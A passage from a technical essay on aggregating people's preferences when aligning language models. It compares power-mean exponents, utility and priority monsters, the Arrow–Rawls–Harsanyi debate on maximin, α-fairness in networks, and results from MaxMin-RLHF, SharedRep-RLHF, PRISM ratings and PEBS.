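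For p between 0 and 1, a station with m fans of intensity c gets time in proportion to (m·c^p)^(1/(1−p)). Y's share is 24% at p = 0.5 and 65% at p = 0.9. A rising exponent also favors larger groups of fans. If all ten people felt equally strongly, X would get 80% of the time at p = 0, 94% at p = 0.5 and all of it at p = 1. A near-utilitarian objective therefore favors whichever group has the larger total intensity, whether that is a mild majority or an intense minority.

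A language model's policy divides probability among answers much as the manager divides radio time. The same formula applies if each person values only one answer and the designer computes each person's expected reward before combining the rewards across people.

### The same formula in communication networks

Network engineers face this problem whenever users share a connection. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, proposed maximizing the sum of x^(1−α)/(1−α) over users, where x is a user's data rate, or the sum of log x when α = 1. This family, now known as α-fairness, ranks outcomes the same way as the power mean with p = 1 − α, so α = 0 is the plain total, α = 1 is the geometric mean, and very large α approaches maximin. Engineers call the rule at α = 1 proportional fairness and often use it to allocate bandwidth and time traffic signals, according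 to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020).

Mo and Walrand show that users of a single link get equal shares under every rule in the family with α above 0. This agrees with the share formula, since all these users have the same conversion rate. The exponent matters when one user's traffic needs more of the network than another's. In their example, one connection crosses two links, and two others cross one link each. If both links have the same capacity, the long connection gets none of that capacity at p = 1, a fifth at p = 0.5 and a third at p = 0. Its share approaches a half as p falls toward minus infinity.

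In mobile networks, the conversion rate is a phone's data rate, the amount of data it receives per second of the base station's time. Wildman and Weber (2015), in *Utility Maximization for Single-Station User Association in Downlink Cellular Networks*, show that the best division of that time gives each phone a share proportional to its data rate raised to the power (1−α)/α. Substituting p = 1 − α turns this power into p/(1−p), the one in the share formula. They also prove that a phone with a higher data rate gets more time when α is below 1, less when α is above 1, and the same amount at α = 1. In the numerical tests in *Decentralised Resource Allocation and Coordination for 5G Cellular Communication Networks* (2016), too, the user with the better connection got more at α = 0.5, and the user with the worse one got more at α = 2.

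*Proportional Fairness in Multi-channel Multi-rate Wireless Networks* describes the equal shares at α = 1 as a sort of "firewall" among users. One phone's bad signal reduces its own data rate but takes no time away from anyone else. The comparison with people is limited because an engineer can measure a phone's data rate, while the developers of a language model have to infer conversion rates from what people report.

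### Diminishing returns

The linear model assumes that the hundredth unit is worth as much to a person as the first. Usually it is worth less. A simple way to include this is to set u_i = a_i·x_i^b, with b between 0 and 1. With b = 0.5, for example, four times the resources give twice the reward. The same derivation now leads to

x_i proportional to a_i^(p/(1−bp)).

For one person with a = 10 and nine with a = 1, the shares change as follows.

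| Exponent p | Share, linear returns (b = 1) | Share, diminishing returns (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 34% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99999% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 92% |

At p = 1 the power is now only 2. A person with a 1% advantage gets 2% more than each of the others, so the plain average no longer gives everything to whoever is slightly ahead. But a person with a tenfold advantage still gets a hundred times as much as each of the others, which is 92% of the budget here.

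In *Optimality Conditions for Distributive Justice*, Hooker derives the same result for the plain sum, where the power is 1/(1−b). The power is never below 1, however quickly returns diminish. As b approaches 0, shares become proportional to a, and the person with a = 10 still gets 53%. In this model, the plain average divides the budget equally only if everyone has the same a.

This weakens a common defense of the plain average, which is that it already favors people who have little because resources do more good for them. Diminishing returns protect ordinary people from someone slightly more efficient at turning resources into reward, but protect them poorly from someone with a very large advantage.

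When returns diminish, equal shares also produce a larger fraction of the highest possible total reward. In the example with ten people, Hooker finds that they produce 19% of that total when returns are linear and 58% when b = 0.5.

### Other assumptions behind the shares

Both share formulas assume that someone who receives none of the resource has a reward of 0. If everyone instead starts with a reward of k, so that u_i = k + a_i·x_i, the best division of the 100 units at p = 0 is no longer equal.

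| Starting reward k | Units for the person with a = 10 | Units for each other person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 18.1 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 50.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 91 | 1 |

The "firewall" at p = 0 therefore depends on where the reward scale has its zero. A designer who adds a large constant to every reward to keep them all positive can end up giving most of the budget to the person with the high conversion rate, even under the geometric mean.

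The linear model also puts no limit on what a person can gain. If the reward of the person with a = 10 stops rising after 20 units, maximizing even the plain average gives them only 20 units and leaves 80 for everyone else. A person with a high conversion rate gets the first units, but they get the whole budget only if their reward range is wide enough for their reward to keep rising.

A high conversion rate is different from talent, though the two are easy to confuse. Moulin describes two people who each divide 20 hours between growing corn and leisure, and whose utility is the smaller of their corn and their leisure. One grows two units of corn an hour and the other grows one. When the plain sum of their utilities is maximized, the more productive person works 13.3 hours and has a utility of 6.7, while the other doesn't work and has a utility of 20.

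An hour off reduces the harvest by two units of corn if the productive person takes it and by one if the other does. Including the corn they eat, each unit of utility uses three units of corn for the productive person and two for the other, who therefore has the higher conversion rate. Under the geometric mean, the same amount of corn goes to each, so the productive person ends up with 10 units of utility and the other with 15. The plain sum therefore favors people who need fewer resources to satisfy, regardless of what they contribute.

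### Choosing between whole options

Many decisions don't allow division. For example, a developer may have to choose one of two finished models. Suppose option A gives nine people a reward of 6 each and a tenth person 10, while option B gives the nine 5 each and the tenth 20. Under B, the nine each get 1 less than under A, and the tenth gets 10 more.

| Exponent p | Option A | Option B | Better option |
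|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.31 | 5.74 | A |
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.5 | B |

The two options tie near p = 0.89, where 9·6^p + 10^p = 9·5^p + 20^p. A is better below that value and B is better above it. Fan and colleagues give a starker example with two people, in which the plain average is higher for rewards of 10 and 0 than for rewards of 4 and 4.

With the weights that people have under option A, the tenth person's weighted gain from B exceeds the combined weighted loss of the other nine once p is above 0.79. The actual switch to B happens at a higher p because these weights are accurate only for small changes. When p is below 1, the tenth person's weight falls as their reward rises from 10 to 20.

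If the developer can randomize between A and B, and calculates each stakeholder's expected reward before combining them, the switch from A to B is gradual instead of sudden. The best policy always uses A up to p = 0.79, then uses B increasingly often, and always uses B from p = 0.92. At p = 0.85 it uses B about 18% of the time. Randomizing lets a high-intensity stakeholder get their preferred option some of the time at exponents where they would lose an all-or-nothing choice.

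Option A's average is almost as high as B's, so a designer who uses a lower exponent here gives up very little. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues chose symptom signals for estimating current COVID-19 levels in 43 US states, they found that changing the exponent improved performance for the least-served states by up to 40% without lowering overall performance. A designer who chooses the option with the lower average gives up more when the averages are further apart.

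### Exponents above 1

At p = 1, moving reward from one person to another doesn't change the objective if the total stays the same. Above 1, concentrating the same total in one person raises the objective. Moulin illustrates this with the sum of squares (p = 2). Because (u_1 + u_2)² is larger than u_1² + u_2² for positive rewards, giving all the reward to one of two people scores higher than splitting it between them. The sum of squares therefore violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which narrowing the gap between two people by a transfer from the better-off to the worse-off never makes the outcome worse.

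When p is above 1 in the linear model, the share formula no longer works because it gives the worst division, while the best division gives everything to a single person. *Location Aware Opportunistic Bandwidth Sharing between Static and Mobile Users* (2016) finds this for two classes of phone user. One class gets the whole band when the exponent is above 1, but the classes share it when the exponent is between 0 and 1, more equally when it is near 0. Even with ten identical people, a rule with an exponent above 1 favors giving everything to one of them. If they split ten units equally and each gets a reward of 1, the quadratic mean is 1, but it rises to 3.16 if one person gets all ten units.

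Diminishing returns raise the exponent at which sharing stops. The formula with b holds as long as b·p is below 1, so with b = 0.5 it holds for p below 2. At p = 1.5, ten identical people would still get equal shares, but the power is already 6, and a person with ten times everyone else's a would get more than 99.99% of the budget. Hooker describes the opposite case, where returns increase (b above 1) and even the plain sum gives everything to one person, including when everyone is identical.

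As p goes to infinity, the weight of the best-off person approaches 1 and everyone else's approaches 0. An option that gives nine people 1 and one person 21 then beats both A and B. If the objective is the maximum itself, all the options tie when someone has a reward of 30 under every option and nobody else ever gets more than 30. This happens even though that person has nothing at stake and would not affect the choice at any finite exponent.

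## How a falling exponent favors hard-to-satisfy stakeholders

Lowering the exponent moves influence from people with high rewards to people with low ones, some of whom gain very little from it. The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed this problem in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), his review of *A Theory of Justice*, the 1971 book in which the philosopher John Rawls defended maximin. Arrow points out that some people may get more satisfaction than others from the same extra wealth, in which case maximizing the sum of utilities means shifting wealth to these "more sensitive" people. Maximin avoids this but has a parallel problem, because someone who can't get much pleasure from anything, for psychological or physical reasons, may well be the worst-off person in society. That person then becomes the "touchstone of distribution policy", although extra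 income does little for them.

### Claret and haemophilia

Rawls tried to avoid comparing people's satisfactions by comparing their shares of "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which people need whatever they want from life. Arrow imagines one person satisfied with water and soy flour and another desperate without plovers' eggs and claret from before the phylloxera blight. By this measure, they are equally well off if they have the same income. Few readers will object, because a taste for old claret seems a poor reason to give someone more money.

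Arrow's next example is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. Here it is much harder to accept that equal incomes make people equally well off.

The second example makes the first hard to dismiss because in both, one person needs more money than others to reach an ordinary level of satisfaction. A rule based only on income gives neither person extra money, while a rule based only on satisfaction may give it to both. The power mean depends only on satisfaction, so an illness and an expensive taste that lower someone's reward by the same amount affect it equally.

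Arrow argues that if Rawls added health to the list of primary goods, someone would have to decide how much wealth makes up for how much ill health. People differ about that, so the problem of comparing their utilities would return.

### Dividing a budget below p = 0

With linear returns, a hard-to-satisfy person's share follows from x_i proportional to a_i^(p/(1−p)). Suppose 100 units are divided among one person with a conversion rate of 0.1 and nine people with a rate of 1. The last column uses diminishing returns instead, with u_i = a_i·x_i^0.5.

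| Exponent p | Share of the person with a = 0.1 | That person's reward | Reward of each other person | Share with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.11 | 11 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| −1 | 26% | 2.6 | 8.2 | 34% |
| −5 | 43% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 75% |
| → −∞ | 53% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 92% |

The slow converter gains the advantage when p falls below 0, because two effects cancel at p = 0. With equal shares and linear returns, the slow converter has a reward of 1 and the others have 10, so the slow converter's weight is 10^(1−p) times anyone else's. But each extra unit raises their reward only a tenth as much, so a unit given to them has 10^(−p) times the effect on the objective. That is a tenth as much at p = 1, the same at p = 0 and ten times as much at p = −1.

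In the linear case, switching from equal shares to maximin raises one person's reward from 1 to 5.3 and lowers the other nine people's rewards from 10 to 5.3 each. The total falls from 91 to 53.

Diminishing returns make this worse. If reward grows with the square root of the resource, someone with a tenth of the conversion rate needs a hundred times the resource to reach the same reward. Under maximin, everyone ends up with a reward of 0.96, whereas equal shares would give the other nine people 3.16 each and the slow converter 0.32. At p = 0.5, the same assumption cut the share of a person with a conversion rate of 10 from 53% to 34%, so it weakens a utility monster even though it strengthens a hard-to-satisfy stakeholder. It also brings the problem closer to exponents that designers might choose. The slow converter gets half the budget at about p = −21 with linear returns, but at p = −1.8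 with diminishing returns.

A large population limits a hard-to-satisfy person's share more than it limits a utility monster's. At p = 1 with linear returns, the person with the highest conversion rate gets the whole budget, however many other people there are. Under maximin, a person whose rate is r times lower than that of m other people gets a share of r/(r + m). With a million others and r = 10, this is about 0.001%. To get half the budget, the person's rate would have to be a million times lower than the others', or a thousand times lower if returns diminish as above.

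The share keeps growing as the person becomes harder to help. With linear returns, maximin gives someone with a conversion rate of 0.001 a 99% share in a group with nine others. If the rate is exactly 0, this person's reward is 0 under every division, so maximin ranks all divisions equally. Leximin, which breaks such ties, gives this person nothing.

### A group that never catches up

In these examples everyone starts with a reward of 0, so maximin stops favoring the slow converter once all rewards are equal. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where the rewards never become equal. Planners have a few interventions to hand out each round, among people whose condition changes with or without help.

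The main example is a diabetes program with a limited number of blood sugar monitors. One group of patients is good with technology and improves quickly with a monitor. A second group needs monitors for about twice as long to reach a healthy state, and a third improves without them. Maximizing total improvement means giving the monitors to the first group instead of the second. The second group is harder to satisfy, but most people would probably think it has a good claim to the monitors.

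For maximin, Killian and colleagues give the next unit to whichever group has the lowest average reward and repeat this until the budget runs out. Suppose the first group's reward is C(b + 1) when it gets b units, and the second group's is ε(b + 1), where C is very large and ε is very small. The second group is still the worst off after every unit, so it gets the whole budget. With C = 100, ε = 0.01 and ten units, the rules compare as follows.

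| Rule | Units for each group | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 and 0 | 1,100 and 0.01 |
| Geometric mean | 5 and 5 | 600 and 0.06 |
| Maximin | 0 and 10 | 100 and 0.11 |

Compared with the plain average, maximin lowers the first group's reward by 1,000 and raises the second group's by 0.1. The first group's reward is still about 900 times the second's, so the change hardly makes the groups more equal. The problem also arises before the limit, since with these numbers the second group gets everything at every exponent below about −0.35.

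Killian and colleagues also give a milder example, with rewards of 2b + 1 and 4(b + 1) and two indivisible units. Maximin gives both units to the first group, which overtakes the second, with rewards of 5 and 4. The geometric mean leads to rewards of 3 and 8, and the plain average to 1 and 12. Helping the worse-off group lowers the total much less here, from a maximum of 13 to 9 under maximin.

In one study's simulated diabetes program, some policies made outcomes three times more balanced between groups while keeping 90% of the largest possible gain in efficiency. Helping a hard-to-satisfy group can therefore sacrifice little efficiency when the help works, but the loss becomes extreme when the group stays behind no matter what anyone does.

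### One person against nine

A designer choosing between two whole options can face the same conflict. Suppose option A gives nine people a reward of 8 each and a tenth person 2, while option B gives the nine 4 each and the tenth 2.5.

| Exponent p | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 3.85 | A |
| 0 | 6.96 | 3.82 | A |
| −1 | 6.15 | 3.77 | A |
| −5 | 3.16 | 3.50 | B |
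| → −∞ | 2 | 2.5 | B |

B scores higher only when p is below about −3.9. Choosing B lowers the nine people's total reward by 36 units and raises the tenth person's by half a unit. If the designer can randomize, and calculates expected rewards before combining them, the best policy starts to use B when p falls to −2.1, uses it 78% of the time at −5, and always uses it at −8.1 and below.

At any finite exponent, the number of people who lose still matters. If 99 people rather than nine stand to lose half their reward, B wins only below about p = −7, and with a million people, only below about p = −20. Under maximin, B wins however many people lose. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off without ignoring everyone else can therefore choose a moderately negative exponent for decisions like this one. Such an exponent is less safe for dividing a budget, because slow converters start to gain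 an advantage as soon as p falls just below 0.

### Harsanyi's case against maximin

Rawls defended maximin by asking what principles people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Harsanyi had earlier used the same thought experiment to defend the plain average. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that Rawls combined this thought experiment with a bad decision rule. Someone who judged every option by its worst possible outcome would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York because the flight to Chicago might crash. In Harsanyi's view, choosing maximin without knowing who you will be amounts to acting as if you were almost certain to be the worst-off person.

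Arrow shows that positions exist between these two. Suppose you have an equal chance of being anyone and, being averse to risk, you maximize the average of −U^(−a) for some positive a. This ranks societies in the same order as the power mean with p = −a, and it approaches maximin as a grows. A lower exponent can therefore represent more caution about who you might turn out to be. But Arrow notes that utilities derived from people's choices among gambles already reflect their aversion to risk, so lowering the exponent for this reason may count that aversion twice.

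In one of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that under maximin the doctor should give the drug to the cancer patient, because that patient is less fortunate. But this doesn't follow if the rewards measure how long each patient will live. Whoever goes without the drug is then the worst off, so maximin ranks the two choices equally and leximin favors the healthy patient. Harsanyi's conclusion requires the cancer patient to count as worse off even when that patient gets the drug and the other dies.

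His second example avoids this problem. A society has leftover resources that it can't divide. It could teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and an all-consuming interest in the subject, or it could train someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces and get some minor satisfaction from it. The second person is worse off either way, so maximin favors the training, even if it were so expensive that many other people had to go without higher education.

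Rawls answered that maximin is meant for a society's large institutions and doesn't apply to decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi replied that the examples are easy to enlarge. A country's decision whether to give scarce medical resources to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill can affect hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked how many people a decision must involve before different moral principles apply to it. The arithmetic supports his reply, because multiplying the number of people on both sides by the same factor doesn't change how any power mean ranks the options.

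Harsanyi's examples are a strong case against the maximin limit, but they don't establish that p = 1 is best. The mathematician's claim depends on "deeper" and "more intensive" satisfaction, and a utility monster's claim also depends on intensity. Harsanyi accepts maximin as a useful approximation in some practical work, such as setting income taxes, partly because it requires less detailed comparisons between people.

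### The priority monster

A finite exponent can also give one very badly off person enormous influence. Chappell notes that prioritarians may face this problem with Pummer's "priority monster", whose slightest relief would justify great harm to everyone else.

How much loss to others one person's gain can outweigh in a power mean depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose nine people each have a reward of 10 and a tenth has 0.001. A change would double the tenth person's reward to 0.002 and lower the other nine rewards. The table shows how low those nine rewards could fall before the change stopped raising the power mean.

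| Exponent p | Lowest reward for each of the nine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9999 |
| 0.5 | 9.99 |
| 0 | 9.26 |
| −0.5 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0.018 |
| → −∞ | 0.001 |

The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so doubling one person's tiny reward makes up for at most a 7.4% loss for each of the other nine people. When the exponent p is below 0, the term u^p grows without limit as a reward approaches 0, and the tenth person's term can outweigh all the others combined. At p = −1, doubling a tiny enough reward raises the mean even if the nine comfortable people each lose more than 99% of theirs.

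A priority monster can also result from where the reward scale happens to put zero. If the designer adds 1 to every reward before taking the mean, the nine people's rewards can fall only to 9.99 on the original scale at p = −1. The change leaves the tenth person no better or worse off, but their reward is no longer close to 0.

### Responsibility for tastes

Rawls answered Arrow in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982). He argues that people help form their own preferences and can adjust them to the income they can reasonably expect. People with modest tastes have presumably done so, and it would be unfair to give them less to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline. He adds that desires, "however intense", are not in themselves reasons in matters of justice. If he is right, neither a utility monster nor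 a lover of old claret has a claim to extra resources merely because of what they want.

This answer doesn't help the haemophiliac, because Rawls sets special medical needs aside and assumes that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who defended equality of resources over equality of welfare, held that disabilities can justify compensation but tastes that people identify with can't. He treated unwanted cravings more like disabilities.

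Changing the exponent cannot implement either answer, because both depend on why someone's reward is low. Rawls also insists that his principle applies to primary goods, and that reading it as maximin over utilities is a serious misunderstanding. Machine-learning researchers who call the minimum of several rewards "Rawlsian" are using the version he rejected.

### Training for the worst-off group

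*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to language models. The method first groups annotators by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refitting each model on its assigned annotators, and repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. Training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

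In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on a single pooled reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while the maximin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and replaced human annotators with GPT-4. The next table covers three pairs of groups and shows how often GPT-4, judging from each group's point of view, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The ratios give the mix of annotators used for the single-reward models. At 10:1, the second group is the minority.

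| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% and 60.0% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 55.1% and 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% and 56.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.0% and 46.0% |
| Third | 57.8% and 55.6% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The 1:1 column is a fairer comparison than the last column because the maximin models learned from evenly divided annotators. Most differences in the 1:1 column are between one and four percentage points, and the test had only 50 prompts. The differences are largest in the last column, where the single reward mostly reflects the majority.

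Training a separate reward model for each group requires enough data from every group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority badly until the minority made up about 20% of the annotators. Their method keeps the maximin objective but uses everyone's data to train a shared layer that represents common traits. Each group's reward is its own weighted mix of those traits.

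They tested it on film reviews and school math problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted mainly positive sentiment with some brevity. For the math problems, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred short ones and the minority preferred detailed explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
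|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on math. The shared layer helped at every minority share on reviews, but on math it helped only at shares up to 10% and did worse at 15% and 20%. The version published in 2026 reports a gain of up to 20% in win rate, which matches the math result with a 5% minority.

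Neither paper's main experiments included a group that was hard to satisfy. In the film-review tests, a short, positive review could please both groups, and in the larger test by Chakraborty and colleagues, both groups preferred the maximin model to the original. The math task comes closest to a real conflict, since an explanation can't be both brief and elaborate, but the main results give only the minority's scores, so they don't show what the majority lost. These experiments are evidence that maximin training can protect a minority when a good compromise exists, but they don't measure how much everyone else loses when one group's reward stays low.

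In a theoretical result from the same work, Mukherjee and colleagues state that the worst-off group under their objective is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy, which roughly means the group with the weakest preferences among answers. Maximin training would then serve that group. But the result can't hold for every choice of zero point for the rewards, because adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing anyone's ideal policy.

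Suppose a model can give answer X or answer Y. One group prefers X by 2 units of reward, and another prefers Y by 0.2. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the original model, the best maximin policy gives Y 91% of the time if each group's less preferred answer counts as 0. If each group's preferred answer counts as 0 instead, so that the other answer is negative, the best policy gives Y 9% of the time. Both scales fit the groups' comparisons equally well.

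## Intensity in numerical ratings

Numerical ratings seem to avoid this ambiguity, because all annotators rate answers on a scale with the same endpoints. Ratings also record how much better one answer is than another, so people who report larger differences have more influence on a plain average.

### From a rating to the average

Suppose three people rate answers A and B from 0 to 100.

| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | Gap (A − B) |
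|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 50 | +5 |
| Second | 55 | 50 | +5 |
| Third | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Mean | 46.7 | 48.3 | −1.7 |

Two of the three raters prefer A, but B has the higher mean because the third rater's gap is larger than the other two combined. If the third rater had still preferred B but rated A at 30 and B at 35, A would have had the higher mean, 46.7 to 45.

A simple model of a rating is

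rating = offset + stretch × reward.

A person's offset is how high they tend to rate answers in general, and their stretch is how many points they use for one unit of reward. When everyone rates both answers, offsets don't affect which answer has the higher plain average, but tripling a person's stretch triples their contribution to the difference between the averages.

The average gap across a group equals the average stretch times the average difference in reward, plus the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive if people who favor A tend to stretch the scale more than people who favor B, and negative if they tend to stretch it less. If stretch is unrelated to preference, the covariance is close to zero in a large group, because some people with wide ranges favor A and others favor B. In the example, the only person who prefers B also has the widest range, which decides the result.

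In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk with 21 language models and rate the replies. They ranked the models by raw ratings, and again after adjusting for each person's usual level and spread of ratings. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, so how people used the scale probably had little to do with which models they liked. But these rankings average over many topics, and scale use could still be related to people's preferences on a single contested question.

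Offsets matter when people rate different answers. Suppose a lenient rater would give A 85 and B 80, and a strict one would give A 45 and B 40. If the lenient rater rates only B and the strict one rates only A, B wins by 80 to 45, even though both raters prefer A. With random assignment, such reversals become rarer as the number of raters grows.

Offsets also matter at every exponent except 1. Suppose the lenient rater scores A at 86 and B at 80, while the strict one scores A at 40 and B at 45. The plain average favors A by 63 to 62.5, but the geometric mean favors B by 60 to 58.7. The geometric mean counts the strict rater's low marks as low welfare, so a rater who habitually marks low gets the same advantage as one who is hard to satisfy.

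### The ends of the scale as a cap

On a scale from 0 to 100, nobody can report a gap larger than 100. If one rater gives B 100 and A 0, and everyone else prefers A by 5 points, that rater can outvote at most 19 people and ties with 20. Against a million people with the same mild preference, the rater has almost no effect. A being with a thousand times as much at stake as anyone else couldn't report that difference, and its ratings would look like those of any person who uses both ends of the scale.

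A coarser scale lowers the cap on how many others one rater can outvote. On a five-point scale, the largest gap between two different ratings is 4 and the smallest is 1, so one rater can outvote at most three others. On a two-point scale, every gap is the same size and the average becomes a majority vote.

However, coarse scales lose mild preferences. If each point on a five-point scale covers 20 points of the original scale, the first two raters in the example give both answers a 3, while the third gives A a 2 and B a 3. B still wins, and the ratings no longer show that most people preferred A.

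The cap works well only near p = 1. With p = −1 and ratings from 1 to 100, raising one person's rating from 1 to 2 outweighs lowering nine other people's ratings from 100 to 16 each. A rating scale with a low minimum can still produce a priority monster.

### Why a shared scale doesn't make ratings comparable

In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) criticized the then-standard practice of comparing text generators by averaging annotators' ratings of their output. They pointed out that one annotator might score everything between 0 and 10, and another everything between 90 and 100. These two would have equal influence on a plain average of the same answers, since both ranges are 10 points wide. An annotator who uses the range from 0 to 100 would have ten times as much influence as either.

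Drawing on work by Boutilier, they show that averaging is justified if all annotators agree on the best and worst possible outcomes and give those outcomes the same two numbers. Researchers can come close to this in machine translation by showing everyone a correct and an incorrect translation, but open-ended writing has no single best answer to show.

Even where possible, fixing the ends of the rating scale treats the difference between the best and worst outcomes as equally important to everyone. That is a choice about how to compare people, much like setting everyone's utility for a day off to 1.

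Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed asking annotators for the probability that they would prefer one system's output to another's. In a test with stories, this method recovered all five expected orderings, while averaging five-point ratings recovered two. Probabilities have a common unit, which makes them easier to average. But they measure how often a person prefers a system, so someone who always prefers it slightly gives the same answer as someone who always prefers it strongly.

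### Estimating each rater's offset and stretch

If the same person rates many answers, developers can estimate that person's offset and stretch. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this with PRISM data. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. The method starts with one reward model for everybody, which Raj trained on pooled preferences, and then fits a line for each rater j:

rating = α_j × (reward model's score) + β_j + error.

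Here α_j is the stretch and β_j the offset. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each estimate toward the average for all raters. The person's own estimate gets the weight

ω = τ²/(τ² + V),

where τ² is how much raters really vary and V is the uncertainty of that person's estimate. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the person's own estimate and the average. With more ratings V shrinks, and the person's own data count for more.

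Raj tested the method on 1,394 raters by predicting ratings left out when fitting the lines. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a miss and gives extra weight to large ones.

| Method | Error in points | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | baseline |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
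| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.6% |

The gain over pooling is about two points on a 100-point scale. Most of it comes from adjusting for raters' offsets, which have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for adjusting only the stretch. Most of what PEBS corrects therefore has no effect on a plain average of ratings for the same answers, although it would matter at lower exponents.

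The estimated stretch is also an imperfect measure of how widely someone uses the scale. The slope of a fitted line equals the correlation between the person's ratings and the model's scores, multiplied by the spread of the ratings and divided by the spread of the scores. A rater with a spread of 30 and a correlation of 0.2 therefore gets the same slope as one with a spread of 10 and a correlation of 0.6. This is a serious weakness when looking for high-intensity stakeholders who want something unusual, because someone who uses the whole scale but disagrees with the shared reward model can look like a person with mild preferences.

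PEBS also preserves the extra influence of people who use wide ranges, because it predicts the rating each person would give on their own scale. A developer who averages these predictions would need a further step, such as rescaling the ratings, to remove that influence. Raters in this group also supplied different numbers of ratings, from 6 to 144 each. If a developer pools all ratings with equal weight, the most active person counts 24 times as much as the least active, whatever their ranges.

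Raj reports several other limits.

- **Order of answers.** A line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers a person is predicted to prefer. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without the individual adjustments.
- **Few ratings.** PEBS beat the pooled line only for people with at least five ratings, and did worse at around three.
- **Unusual raters.** Predictions became worse for 28.1% of raters. People with few ratings move furthest toward the average, which is a problem if they really are unusual.
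- **Ordered categories.** On a dataset with five-point preferences, a formula that had forecast the gain well elsewhere predicted 18%, and the actual gain was 0.5%.
- **Other base models.** In a test that treated five quality scores as if they were five raters, the error rose sharply with reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B.

The gain on PRISM also fell to 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations, and a rival method that groups similar users reached 8.1% on that test. But the basic finding held up on PluriHarms, a dataset of 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts were. PEBS reduced the error there by 9.7%.

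### Training on different groups' ratings

Differences in ratings can carry over into a model's behavior. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI-26 conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more so than White participants did.

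The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models separately on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups being compared. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White rather than Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046. So the groups that had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware produced models that scored lower on that trait, possibly because ratings from people who are already satisfied leave less for training to correct.

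Ali and colleagues ask which group's preferences dominate. Their comparisons show that changing the raters changes the model, but they can't show which group dominates because no model learned from two competing groups in known proportions. Testing that would require training a model on such a mixture and measuring how closely the result matches each group's preferences.

The study's other experiments bear more directly on intensity. They compare ways of preparing the same toxicity ratings for training.

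| Preparation of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating per reply | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority rating per reply | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rater per reply | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous replies only | −0.039 |

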